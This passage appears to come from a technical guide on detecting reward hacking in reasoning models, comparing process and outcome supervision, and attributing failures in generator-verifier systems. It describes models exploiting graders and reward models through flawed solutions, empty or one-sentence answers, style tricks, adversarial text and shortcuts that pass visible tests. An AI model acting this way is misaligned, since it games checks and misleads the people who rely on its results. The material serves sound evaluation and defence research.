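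2. **Run every task at three or more thinking budgets**, including the lowest available. Keep the prompt and tools the same, and record how many tokens the model actually used. Count unfinished answers separately, because a budget that cuts off the response lowers the pass rate for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

3. **Change the surface of each task but not its logic.** If the answer is a rule or a program, run that same answer on a renamed copy, as Helff and colleagues did. For other answers, give the model a new version with different names, file names or order of options. Do this at every budget, because answers vary from run to run and new wording can change the difficulty.

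4. **Add hidden checks** for shortcuts that renaming would miss. These can include new inputs, recomputed intermediate results and a log of the files the model opened. Keep the checks outside the model's workspace.

5. **Compare the visible and hidden pass rates as the budget grows**, separately for each level of difficulty. The visible rate uses only the ordinary check, and the hidden rate requires an answer to pass the additional checks as well.

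| Visible pass rate | Hidden pass rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | The model solves more tasks |
| Rises | Rises less, stays level or falls | The visible check accepts more errors, possibly shortcuts |
| Stays level | Falls | Accepted errors replace real solutions |
| Falls | Falls equally | Distraction or another ordinary failure |

On the hardest train problems, GPT-5-mini's visible pass rate rose from 8% at low effort to 68% at high effort, while its hidden pass rate rose from 8% to 44%. Calculating shortcuts as a share of the tasks the model failed to solve properly would also be useful.

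6. **Read the answers that pass only the visible check.** A program can fail on new inputs because of an honest bug, and only some of these answers will be shortcuts. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, so a chain of thought that mentions no shortcut doesn't rule one out.

7. **Test whether the difference could be chance.** Count the tasks with a shortcut only at the high budget and those with one only at the low budget. If thinking time made no difference, the two counts should be similar, and a split of six to none would occur about 3% of the time. If the true rate rises from 0% to 5%, about 210 tasks give a 95% chance of finding at least six shortcuts. A rise from 0% to 1% takes about 1,050 tasks.

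8. **Repeat part of the test with a line stating that it measures behaviour.** If that line changes the results, the rate in ordinary use may be higher than the test suggests.

9. **If the gap grows, repair the check before cutting the budget.** Thaman moved the grader and its files out of reach, tightened the format checks, randomized intermediate outputs and verified each step. Together these changes lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A smaller thinking budget makes sense once the hidden pass rate stops rising, since any further gain in the visible rate then comes from accepted errors.

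## Choosing between process and outcome supervision

For the fraction problem, outcome supervision only needs a program that compares the final answer with 14. This check takes little compute, and fluent writing doesn't help a wrong answer pass it. But bad reasoning also passes if it leads to the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained on final answers. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and then gave the correct answer, 12.

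Process supervision would mark those steps as wrong. It also gives more information about failures. When nearly every attempt at a hard problem fails, learning that another one failed helps little, but a label on its first false line shows that every earlier line was sound. Tree search needs step scores anyway, because it must compare unfinished solutions.

The drawback is that step scores usually come from a learned judge, which can be wrong. In an example from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags match again. The incorrect solution had five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice moved. The PRM accepted the mistake, which sounds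 reasonable on a quick reading.

Programs can check steps in some settings. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each operation against its declared input and output types, which requires no step labels and no learned judge. However, an operation can return the right type of result with the wrong value, so type checking covers only part of what a PRM is meant to assess.

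### The safety argument for process supervision

Ought's *The spectrum* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), better known as "Supervise process, not outcomes", gives the main safety argument for process supervision. Developers can't fully specify the results they want, so they train systems on measures that don't always distinguish good results from results that only seem good. As systems become more capable, more optimization goes into raising those measures. If corrupting a sensor or an institution raises a measure more easily than doing the job, optimization will eventually lead to that corruption.

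Process supervision divides a task into parts that people understand and judges each part by how well it does its own job. Its proponents cite the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its plan and modules, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The approach also suits tasks such as long-range policy, where results take too long to arrive.

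Uesato and colleagues make the argument more precise with the example of an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction, which could gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't alter the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the action for causing that change. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that this idea is now also called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA). Training doesn't account for an action's later effects, though the person approving the action may consider them.

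The argument works if a person judges each step on its merits. But the automatic labels described earlier credit a step for its effect on the outcome, which brings back the incentive that process supervision was supposed to remove. That person also has to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues mention chip design, where an outcome measure can use power consumption and area, while judging the design process would take detailed expert knowledge.

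Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure toward outcome supervision. Developers can nearly always improve a system on a single metric by training all its parts together for that metric, although the parts then lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing had already shifted to this kind of training, and reasoning models later did the same with RLVR.

### The early comparisons

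Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. For process supervision, the model was trained to imitate human-written solutions. For outcome supervision, it was given only five worked examples, generated its own solutions, and was trained on those with the right final answer. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model. The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on final-answer labels, and the process reward model (PRM) on human labels for 1,560 solutions.

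| How the generator learned | How the system chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final-answer checks | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

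Both kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy, but final-answer labels require much less annotation, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. Reasoning was better with human solutions, though the error rates are imprecise. The 19.8% reasoning error rate with final-answer labels could be as low as 8% if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 32% if one was enough.

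The last row is surprising because training on ORM scores produced much sounder reasoning than training on final-answer checks, even though the ORM had learned from final answers. Its scores agreed with human step labels for 85% of steps, but with its own final-answer labels for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can judge a step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where false steps rarely lead to right answers.

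Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning, and far more step labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, mostly stopping at the first mistake in each solution. For labelling, the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly. They estimate that labelling these was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random solutions.

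On 500 held-out problems, choosing the solution that the process reward model (PRM) scored highest out of 1,860 gave the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than majority voting, and its gap to the PRM widened as the number of samples grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, while the PRM's did not. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, accuracy was 72.9% with the PRM, 63.8% with the ORM and 61.3% with majority voting.

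The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained three kinds of smaller reward model on the same solutions. One kind learned from the position of the first mistake the large PRM found, another only from whether the large PRM found any mistake, and the third only from whether the final answer was right. Marking any solution with a mistake as wrong worked better than checking final answers, and giving the position of the first mistake worked better still. So the advantage of process supervision came partly from catching bad reasoning behind right answers and partly from locating the mistakes.

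The difference in scale may explain why only Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage in final-answer accuracy from process supervision. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels. Their PRM also started from the ORM's weights, so it had already learned from final answers.

Lightman and colleagues describe process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their experiment supports this only for ranking answers, because they never trained the generator against either reward model.

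### When step labels come from final answers

Some process reward models (PRMs) blur the distinction between process and outcome supervision because they score individual steps but are trained using final answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a PRM as a model that predicts whether each step is correct, but its automatic step labels come from the final answers of completed solutions. An implicit PRM is trained on final-answer labels, and its step scores are derived from how the model rates partial responses.

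The source of a PRM's training labels seems to make little difference when the PRM ranks only a few answers. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs by having each choose the best of eight solutions from a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The PRMs learned from human step labels or final answers, except for one that used no labels. All ten had an average accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8% across three benchmarks, while 69.1% of problems had at least one correct solution among the eight.

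Gadetsky and colleagues build the PRM without labels by inserting a marker for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and using a language model's own probabilities for these markers to estimate where the first mistake is. Judging several solutions together improves the estimates. In ranking, this PRM scored 60.1%, and an otherwise similar one trained on human labels scored 60.0%. The two behaved very differently under reinforcement learning, which applies much stronger optimization pressure.

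### How PRMs fail under pressure

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested open PRMs for mathematics under increasing pressure. The two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success, and a solution's overall score is their score for its last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to detect the first mistake, and the overall score is its lowest step score.

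The first experiment used edited solutions and no optimization. Some edits changed only the style, while others damaged the logic or the match between question and solution. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two larger PRMs.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
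| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| A false assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs largely ignored style, as they should, but the Qwen PRM was much better at detecting changed numbers and false assumptions. For unrelated questions, the discussion describes Skywork as reliably detecting the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen. The test of false assumptions may be too strict, because if a solution adds an assumption and never uses it, the remaining steps can still be valid.

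Tiwari and colleagues optimized short pieces of added text to raise the scores of flawed solutions, then tested the text on eight solutions to new problems. The smaller Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92, but the larger one's rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39. The Qwen PRM's score barely changed or fell. The PRMs therefore varied widely in vulnerability, although eight solutions are too few for precise estimates.

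The most important test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The abstract summarizes these runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

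The trained models had learned different exploits. The one trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much the wording affected the score, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but few of the answers were right, so this doesn't show that the model's reasoning improved.

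This result also shows that an audit of ordinary text, such as the editing test, can easily miss a style that only training would produce. The larger Skywork PRM's scores were insensitive to rephrasing of ordinary solutions, but training against the smaller one produced wording that did raise its score. The difference in size may explain some of this contrast.

With the Qwen PRM, the model learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The sentence contains no mistake, and a reward for step correctness doesn't depend on progress towards an answer.

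Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong, because the Qwen PRM detected most changes to the numbers. Their training test was also unusually unfavorable to PRMs, because the small model they trained rarely solves AIME problems and so produced few correct solutions to reinforce.

### Empty answers and very long steps

Gadetsky and colleagues obtained better results with easier problems and with models that were larger or specialized in mathematics. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems with rewards from final-answer checks, a PRM or both. For the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, final-answer checks alone gave an average accuracy of 43.2% on three benchmarks, while the PRM without labels gave 47.3%. Process rewards can therefore beat an exact outcome check even when only the final answer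 is scored.

But the PRM trained on human labels led to collapse in all three models, in one case within 50 of the planned 532 updates. The PRM trained without labels caused no visible hacking in the two mathematics models, though it did in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. To find out why the two PRMs differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third using the same method as the human-label PRM, but with labels generated by the PRM trained without them.

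| Source of the PRM's labels | What Qwen2.5-7B learned to write |
|---|---|
| People | Nothing, or little more than line breaks |
| None | One correct opening step, after which it stopped |
| The PRM without labels | A full solution in one long step |

The third PRM's result suggests that which exploit appears depends more on the pattern of labels than on the training method. The exploits also differ in how harmful they are. An empty answer is useless, but a solution written as one long step can be correct, as in the published example. However, the PRM gives such a solution only one score, which doesn't show where an error is.

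Adding final-answer checks for 10% of the training data did not reliably help. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hacking began earlier than with the human-label PRM alone.

### Minimum, product or sum

How a system combines step scores affects which exploits raise the overall score. The scores below are invented to show the incentives. Empty steps are harmless remarks that don't advance the solution.

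| Response | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution: five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Wrong solution: four steps at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| The wrong solution plus ten empty steps at 0.95 | 13.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| One empty opening step at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If step scores are summed, every extra step with a positive score raises the total, so a padded wrong solution can beat a short sound one. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, because extra steps can't raise the lowest score and good steps can't make up for a bad one. But each additional step is another chance to get a low score, so the minimum favours solutions with very few steps. The product has the same weakness and also penalizes long solutions whose steps are all sound.

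Gadetsky and colleagues trained with a method from Cheng and colleagues that rewards a response for roughly its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. They report that this delays reward hacking, while Cheng and colleagues consider hacking inevitable when a PRM provides the only reward. The exploits fit the incentives in the table, since empty answers, single opening steps and whole solutions in one step all keep the number of scores low. The one-sentence answers that Tiwari and colleagues found also came from training on a minimum.

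How step scores are combined matters much less when ranking finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product of the step scores and 77.6% with the minimum. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the product with the last step's score for four generators, and the averages differed by at most one percentage point. A generator that has never trained against the PRM has no particular tendency to write empty answers, so this weakness rarely shows up in ranking.

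### Why DeepSeek chose outcome rewards

DeepSeek-AI used neither a learned process reward model nor a learned outcome reward model to train R1-Zero's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that these models risk reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them to keep up takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek-AI instead used rule-based checks of answers and format, which avoided both problems.

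In its account of unsuccessful attempts, the paper also objects to PRMs because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek-AI still considered PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but found that their benefits didn't justify the added computation in large-scale training.

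Tree search failed for related reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and limiting how far the search could expand each point risked leaving it stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a model to score partial answers, and that model was hard to train well enough for repeated improvement.

The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains why it is harder to predict the final result from a partial response when the chain of thought is long. A model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote at the start. A wrong line usually ruins a short proof, but in a long chain it may be an idea that the model tries and drops.

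However, training R1-Zero with outcome rewards produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek-AI first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples and then added a reward for keeping to one language. These measures supervise how the reasoning is written, without using a learned model to judge whether each step is correct.

### What outcome rewards leave unchecked

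Readable reasoning may still have little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of written reasoning before and after RLVR.

The first, causal importance, is how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token k and make the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of its original answer at that point and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

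causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A result near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with almost no reasoning.

The other property, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning determines an answer for an outside reader. A program removes the final answer from the text, and GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

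Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 separate puzzle and mathematics tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Many of the tasks probably didn't need written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. Low importance can therefore mean that the task didn't need the reasoning, rather than that the reasoning hides how the model got its answer. The measure can also be low when the reasoning is useful. If a model finds its answer a fifth of the way through and spends the rest checking it, most cuts to the reasoning leave the answer unchanged.

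Fine-tuning the model on 64 explanations from a stronger model before RLVR raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been near zero. After RLVR, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. The gains in sufficiency remained when a stricter test removed restatements of the question, so the model hadn't simply learned to repeat the question.

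These remedies supervise the reasoning without judging whether each step is correct. But grading written reasoning can still make it less informative, because training then favours text that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Choosing by use

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Checking only the final answer is an incomplete measure when the reasoning steps must also be sound.

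A PRM is safest to use for ranking, which puts the least pressure on it. With eight samples, the source of the labels hardly mattered, but Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM's advantage over the ORM grew with the number of samples. Search repeatedly selects on step scores and can lose correct paths, as described in the section on tree search. Training is the riskiest use, because the model can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates.

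Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process supervision with outcome checks. The results with 10% of the data suggest that occasional checks aren't enough. A stricter design would give step rewards only to responses whose final answer passes the outcome check. An empty answer would then earn nothing, although a response with persuasive but false steps and a correct final answer could still score well.

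| Use | Sensible starting point | When to add or change step scores | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking finished answers | Unit tests or an exact checker if available, otherwise majority voting or a learned verifier | Add a PRM if it beats voting, or if the user needs sound reasoning as well as the right answer | Accuracy of the selected answers at the planned number of samples, and the reasoning in some of them |
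| Guiding search | Scores that predict final success, or exact step checks where the steps are formal | Also judge correctness if the reasoning must be sound; score only finished answers if early scores are unreliable | Whether the paths kept succeed more often than randomly chosen ones, and whether search beats best-of-n at equal cost |
| Training a model | An exact check of the final answer, after fine-tuning on a few examples of clear reasoning | Add step rewards if the final answer can't be checked or the reasoning itself matters | PRM scores for empty, one-sentence and single-step responses, then a short training run with accuracy measured separately |

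## Finding the failing component in a combined system

Suppose a company trains a model with RLVR, has it write sixteen answers to each question, and uses a language-model judge to pick one. The company finds that 70% of the returned answers are right, but it can't tell from that figure whether to retrain the model, replace the judge or draw more answers. A few tests on saved answers can narrow this down, as long as something other than the judge decides which answers are right.

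### When one verifier trains, selects and grades

Errors compound when the same verifier is used for training, selection and grading, because a mistake that gets past one stage also gets past the next. Suppose that before training, 50% of the responses to each question are correct, 1% are errors that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects the rest. With plenty of samples, picking an accepted answer at random gives a correct one 98% of the time (50/51). Suppose training against this verifier then raises the share of accepted errors to 30% and leaves the correct share at 50%. The same selection method now gives a correct answer only 62.5% of the time (50/80), but grading with the verifier still gives a score of 100%. An independent selector that accepted all the correct answers and a tenth of these errors would bring accuracy back to 94% (50/53).

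A verifier may share some errors with a closely related model whose answers it scores. Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6 score answers to competition problems without seeing the reference answers. A random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 74% of the time among Qwen's own answers, and 88% of the time among answers from gpt-oss, an OpenAI model. Shared errors could explain the difference, but so could the mix of answers. The gpt-oss answers came from three effort levels, and some had hit the length limit, which probably made them easy to reject.

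Random errors do less damage in training than in selection. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same flawed checks for both, with a one-billion-parameter model and grade-school maths problems. The table shows how much of the gain from an exact check each flawed check preserved, with two runs for training.

| Flaw in the check | Choosing among 32 answers | Training |
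|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of verdicts reversed | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| Only the format checked | Almost none | 30% and 16% |

Reversing 10% of verdicts narrows the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still receive more reward on average, and training averages over thousands of verdicts. When the same check is used to select an answer, it accepts one in ten wrong answers, and on a hard question these accepted wrong answers can outnumber the right ones.

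Hou measured the two uses separately, so the experiment doesn't show how their errors combine, but it does show the danger of reusing the training check as the grader. The format check scored the models trained with it at nearly 100% accuracy at all 80 steps, while their final accuracy under the exact check was 23% and 26%.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses one judge for training and a stronger "golden" judge to grade new responses, and concludes that training tolerates erroneous rewards. Using separate judges is much safer than using one for both. However, the paper acknowledges that agreement with the golden judge doesn't prove a response correct, and an error that both judges share would raise both the reward and the grade.

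### The isolating tests

**Selecting with true labels** means returning a correct answer whenever the saved answers include one. The resulting accuracy is the coverage, and the selection loss is the coverage minus the system's actual accuracy. With 80 answers per question, Hariri and colleagues found selection losses of 8 to 16 percentage points for four model configurations.

A selection loss can occur because the judge returned no usable choice, even when its actual choices were sound. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 tasks and then pick one. A correct program was available in 457 of the 500 cases, but the models submitted one in only 376. In many of the other cases, the judging step had returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those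 cases raised the total to 437 without further computation. Choosing the program that passed the most public example tests raised it to 453.

Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports 100% coverage with 200 samples on logic puzzles that ask for three yes-or-no answers. Each puzzle has only eight possible combinations of answers, so random guessing would almost certainly have reached 100% too.

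**Removing selection** means scoring single answers or averaging the scores of all the saved ones. The errors that remain come from the model, which may lack the ability or may have learned a shortcut. To tell these apart, one can run a check that training did not use, such as the renaming test, and compare the model with its checkpoint from before RLVR.

Knowing that the training verifier had a flaw isn't enough to identify the failing component, because the model may not have learned to exploit that flaw. In the trigger-phrase experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model rewarded for "reason step by" began repeating the prompt instead of answering, while one rewarded for "Let me verify" gave correct answers without using the phrase.

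**Swapping the verifier** while keeping the answers fixed shows how much of the selection loss a different verifier would recover. **Swapping the generator** while keeping the verifier fixed shows whether the verifier fails in general or only on one model's answers. Zhao and colleagues tried three combinations of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 200 answers per question. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

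| Generator and selection method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, verified by Flash | 5 | 445 | 104 | 84 |
| Pro, verified by Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| Pro, verified by Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Pro, majority vote | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |

On LiveBench Math, the better generator added 15 correct answers and the better verifier added 16. On LiveBench Reasoning, the whole gain of 13 came from the better verifier. The fourth combination, Flash verified by Pro, is missing, so it isn't clear whether the order of the upgrades matters. On MATH, having Flash verify Pro's answers did slightly worse than a plain vote, so swapping in a weaker verifier can be worse than using none.

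Liu and colleagues varied both components more widely, using generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search improved with a larger budget when Skywork or Qwen PRMs guided it. With Math-Shepherd or RLHFlow PRMs, search did worse than majority voting and usually worse than best-of-n. One RLHFlow PRM gave high scores to short responses, which led the search to wrong answers.

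Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to PRMs scoring answers unlike those they were trained on. That is plausible, but the same PRMs also did badly with Qwen2.5-7B, so they may simply be weak. Testing them on answers from the models that generated their training answers would help separate the two explanations.

The best method also depended on the generator's size, with search working best for small generators and best-of-n for large ones. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-n was best at every difficulty level. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some reasoning models do best with short chains of thought at any difficulty, while others benefit from long ones on hard problems. A selection rule that favours short answers could therefore help one generator and harm another.

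**Grading with a hidden or independent check** comes last in the order of components, but it is worth doing on a small sample at the start because the other tests all depend on the labels. The grader can also be too strict. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, programs from Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 93 of 100 tasks, and on 99 once a missing software library was added to the test environment.

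### A worked attribution

The counts in this example are invented. A model trained with RLVR writes sixteen programs for each of 1,000 tasks, and a language-model judge picks one. The training reward came from a set of visible tests, and separate hidden tests detect shortcuts.

| What the company measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Returned programs that pass the visible tests | 880 |
| Returned programs that pass the hidden tests | 700 |
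| Tasks with at least one correct program among the sixteen | 820 |
| Single programs from the trained model | 52% correct, 30% shortcuts |
| Single programs from the checkpoint before RLVR | 45% correct, 2% shortcuts |
| The same sixteen programs with a new judge | 780 correct |
| The earlier checkpoint's programs with the old judge | 735 correct out of a possible 790 |

The system falls 300 tasks short, although it appears to fall only 120 short on the visible tests. The selection loss is 820 − 700 = 120 tasks. The judge picked a shortcut on 80 of these and an ordinary wrong program on the other 40.

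The other 180 tasks have no correct program among the sixteen, and for 100 of them the system returned a shortcut. To see whether training reduced the model's ability to solve these 100, the company draws sixteen programs per task from the earlier checkpoint, which solves 62. Because the trained model has already failed on these tasks, the company also draws a fresh sixteen from it to make the comparison fair, and it solves 12. The difference of 50 estimates how many fewer of these tasks the model solves because of training.

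| Source of the loss | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Selection: an ordinary wrong program chosen over a correct one | 40 |
| Selection and training together: a shortcut chosen over a correct program | 80 |
| Trained-in shortcuts: tasks the earlier checkpoint would have solved | about 50 |
| Generation: tasks beyond both versions of the model | about 130 |

Either a better judge or a model that wrote fewer shortcuts could recover the 80 tasks in the second row, so these failures can't be attributed to one component alone, and the gains from the two repairs shouldn't be added together. Replacing the judge is the sensible first repair because it recovers these tasks without retraining, but it cannot help with the 180 tasks that have no correct program.

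The generator swap shows that the old judge errs mainly on the kinds of programs that training made common. Its selection loss is 55 tasks on the earlier checkpoint's programs, less than half the loss on the trained model's. The combined system scores 735 with the earlier checkpoint and 700 with the trained model, although the earlier checkpoint's single programs are worse. To prove that the visible tests caused the damage, the company would have to train the model again with better tests.

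### Judges that compare answers

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, self-verification needed many checks to produce its gains. The verifier rewrote each solution as a theorem with a proof, looked for errors, and repeated this 50 times per solution. When the top scores were close, it compared solutions in pairs. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. Majority voting chose 1, while verification gave the correct solution a score of 98% and the solutions that answered 1 a score of 36%.

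Selection also became more accurate with more samples, even among questions for which at least one sampled solution was correct. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling and attribute it to larger pools being more likely to contain a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify. The ROC analysis predicts this effect when a verifier's highest scores are its most reliable. The evidence comes from older models, and the AIME set has only 15 questions.

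Comparing solutions raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 on MATH and from 125 to 135 on LiveBench Math, because two solutions often diverge where one of them has an error.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier to make such comparisons without generating text. It takes the generator's internal representations of all the answers as input at once and predicts whether each answer is correct. On difficult maths problems, it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. A version that also uses intermediate answers can stop generation early and matched the baselines' accuracy in less than half the time.

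Kim and colleagues also trained the same architecture on one answer at a time to isolate the benefit of comparison. This is a careful verifier swap, since nothing else differs. However, the comparative design ties the verifier closely to its generator, so a new generator would probably require retraining the verifier. If most answers share a mistake, their agreement may also count in the mistake's favour.

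### What "equal cost" counts

Comparing methods at equal numbers of samples can hide most of the cost. In the full procedure of Zhao and colleagues, checking 200 solutions 50 times each takes about 130 million tokens, or $650 per question at the prices they used. Generating the solutions takes at most 1.6 million tokens. Majority voting with 200 samples is therefore far cheaper, but on AIME it was no more accurate with 10,000 samples than with 50, so spending the difference on more samples would not have helped.

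The compute needed for verification also depends on the type of verifier. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts the arithmetic operations for 32 solutions. A verifier that only outputs a score added 2% to the operations used to generate them, while one that writes out its reasoning used over 50% more operations than generation did. Yang and colleagues list seven earlier comparisons that used a judge, and only two counted its calls toward the budget.

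One comparison caps output tokens, including the judge's, and reports the cost in dollars. On maths problems, judging gave 186 correct answers from 292 sets of three and majority voting gave 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12–21% less. A discount can also change which option is cheaper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a judge solved 52 of 60 problems at $0.176 each, while a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the standard price, Flash was cheaper but still less accurate.

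Longer thinking can be a better use of tokens than checking. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted all the tokens a four-billion-parameter model read and wrote. On MATH-500, making a first attempt of up to 4,096 tokens and then checking the answers that seemed most likely to need it reached 76.3% accuracy with 7,104 tokens per question. A single attempt of up to 8,192 tokens reached 76.0% with 5,124. Many of the shorter attempts had failed only because they hit the token limit. On common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, while voting among five answers raised it to 78.4% with five times the tokens.

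Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the model sees its earlier answers. Independent attempts performed better, even when a perfect verifier chose from both sets. Both methods produced the same number of solutions, but they did not use equal numbers of tokens, because the later attempts in a sequence contained much less reasoning. Gu and colleagues think the main cause of the performance gap is that models tend to repeat an earlier answer instead of exploring. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text did not lower accuracy, so a longer input is probably not the cause.

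For tree search, Xu and colleagues measured the budget in generated tokens. Beam search improved quickly as the budget grew and then levelled off, because the surviving paths had similar, plausible openings. However, token counts don't measure waiting time. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) points out that MCTS wastes less computation than beam search but is slower, because it runs its attempts one after another.

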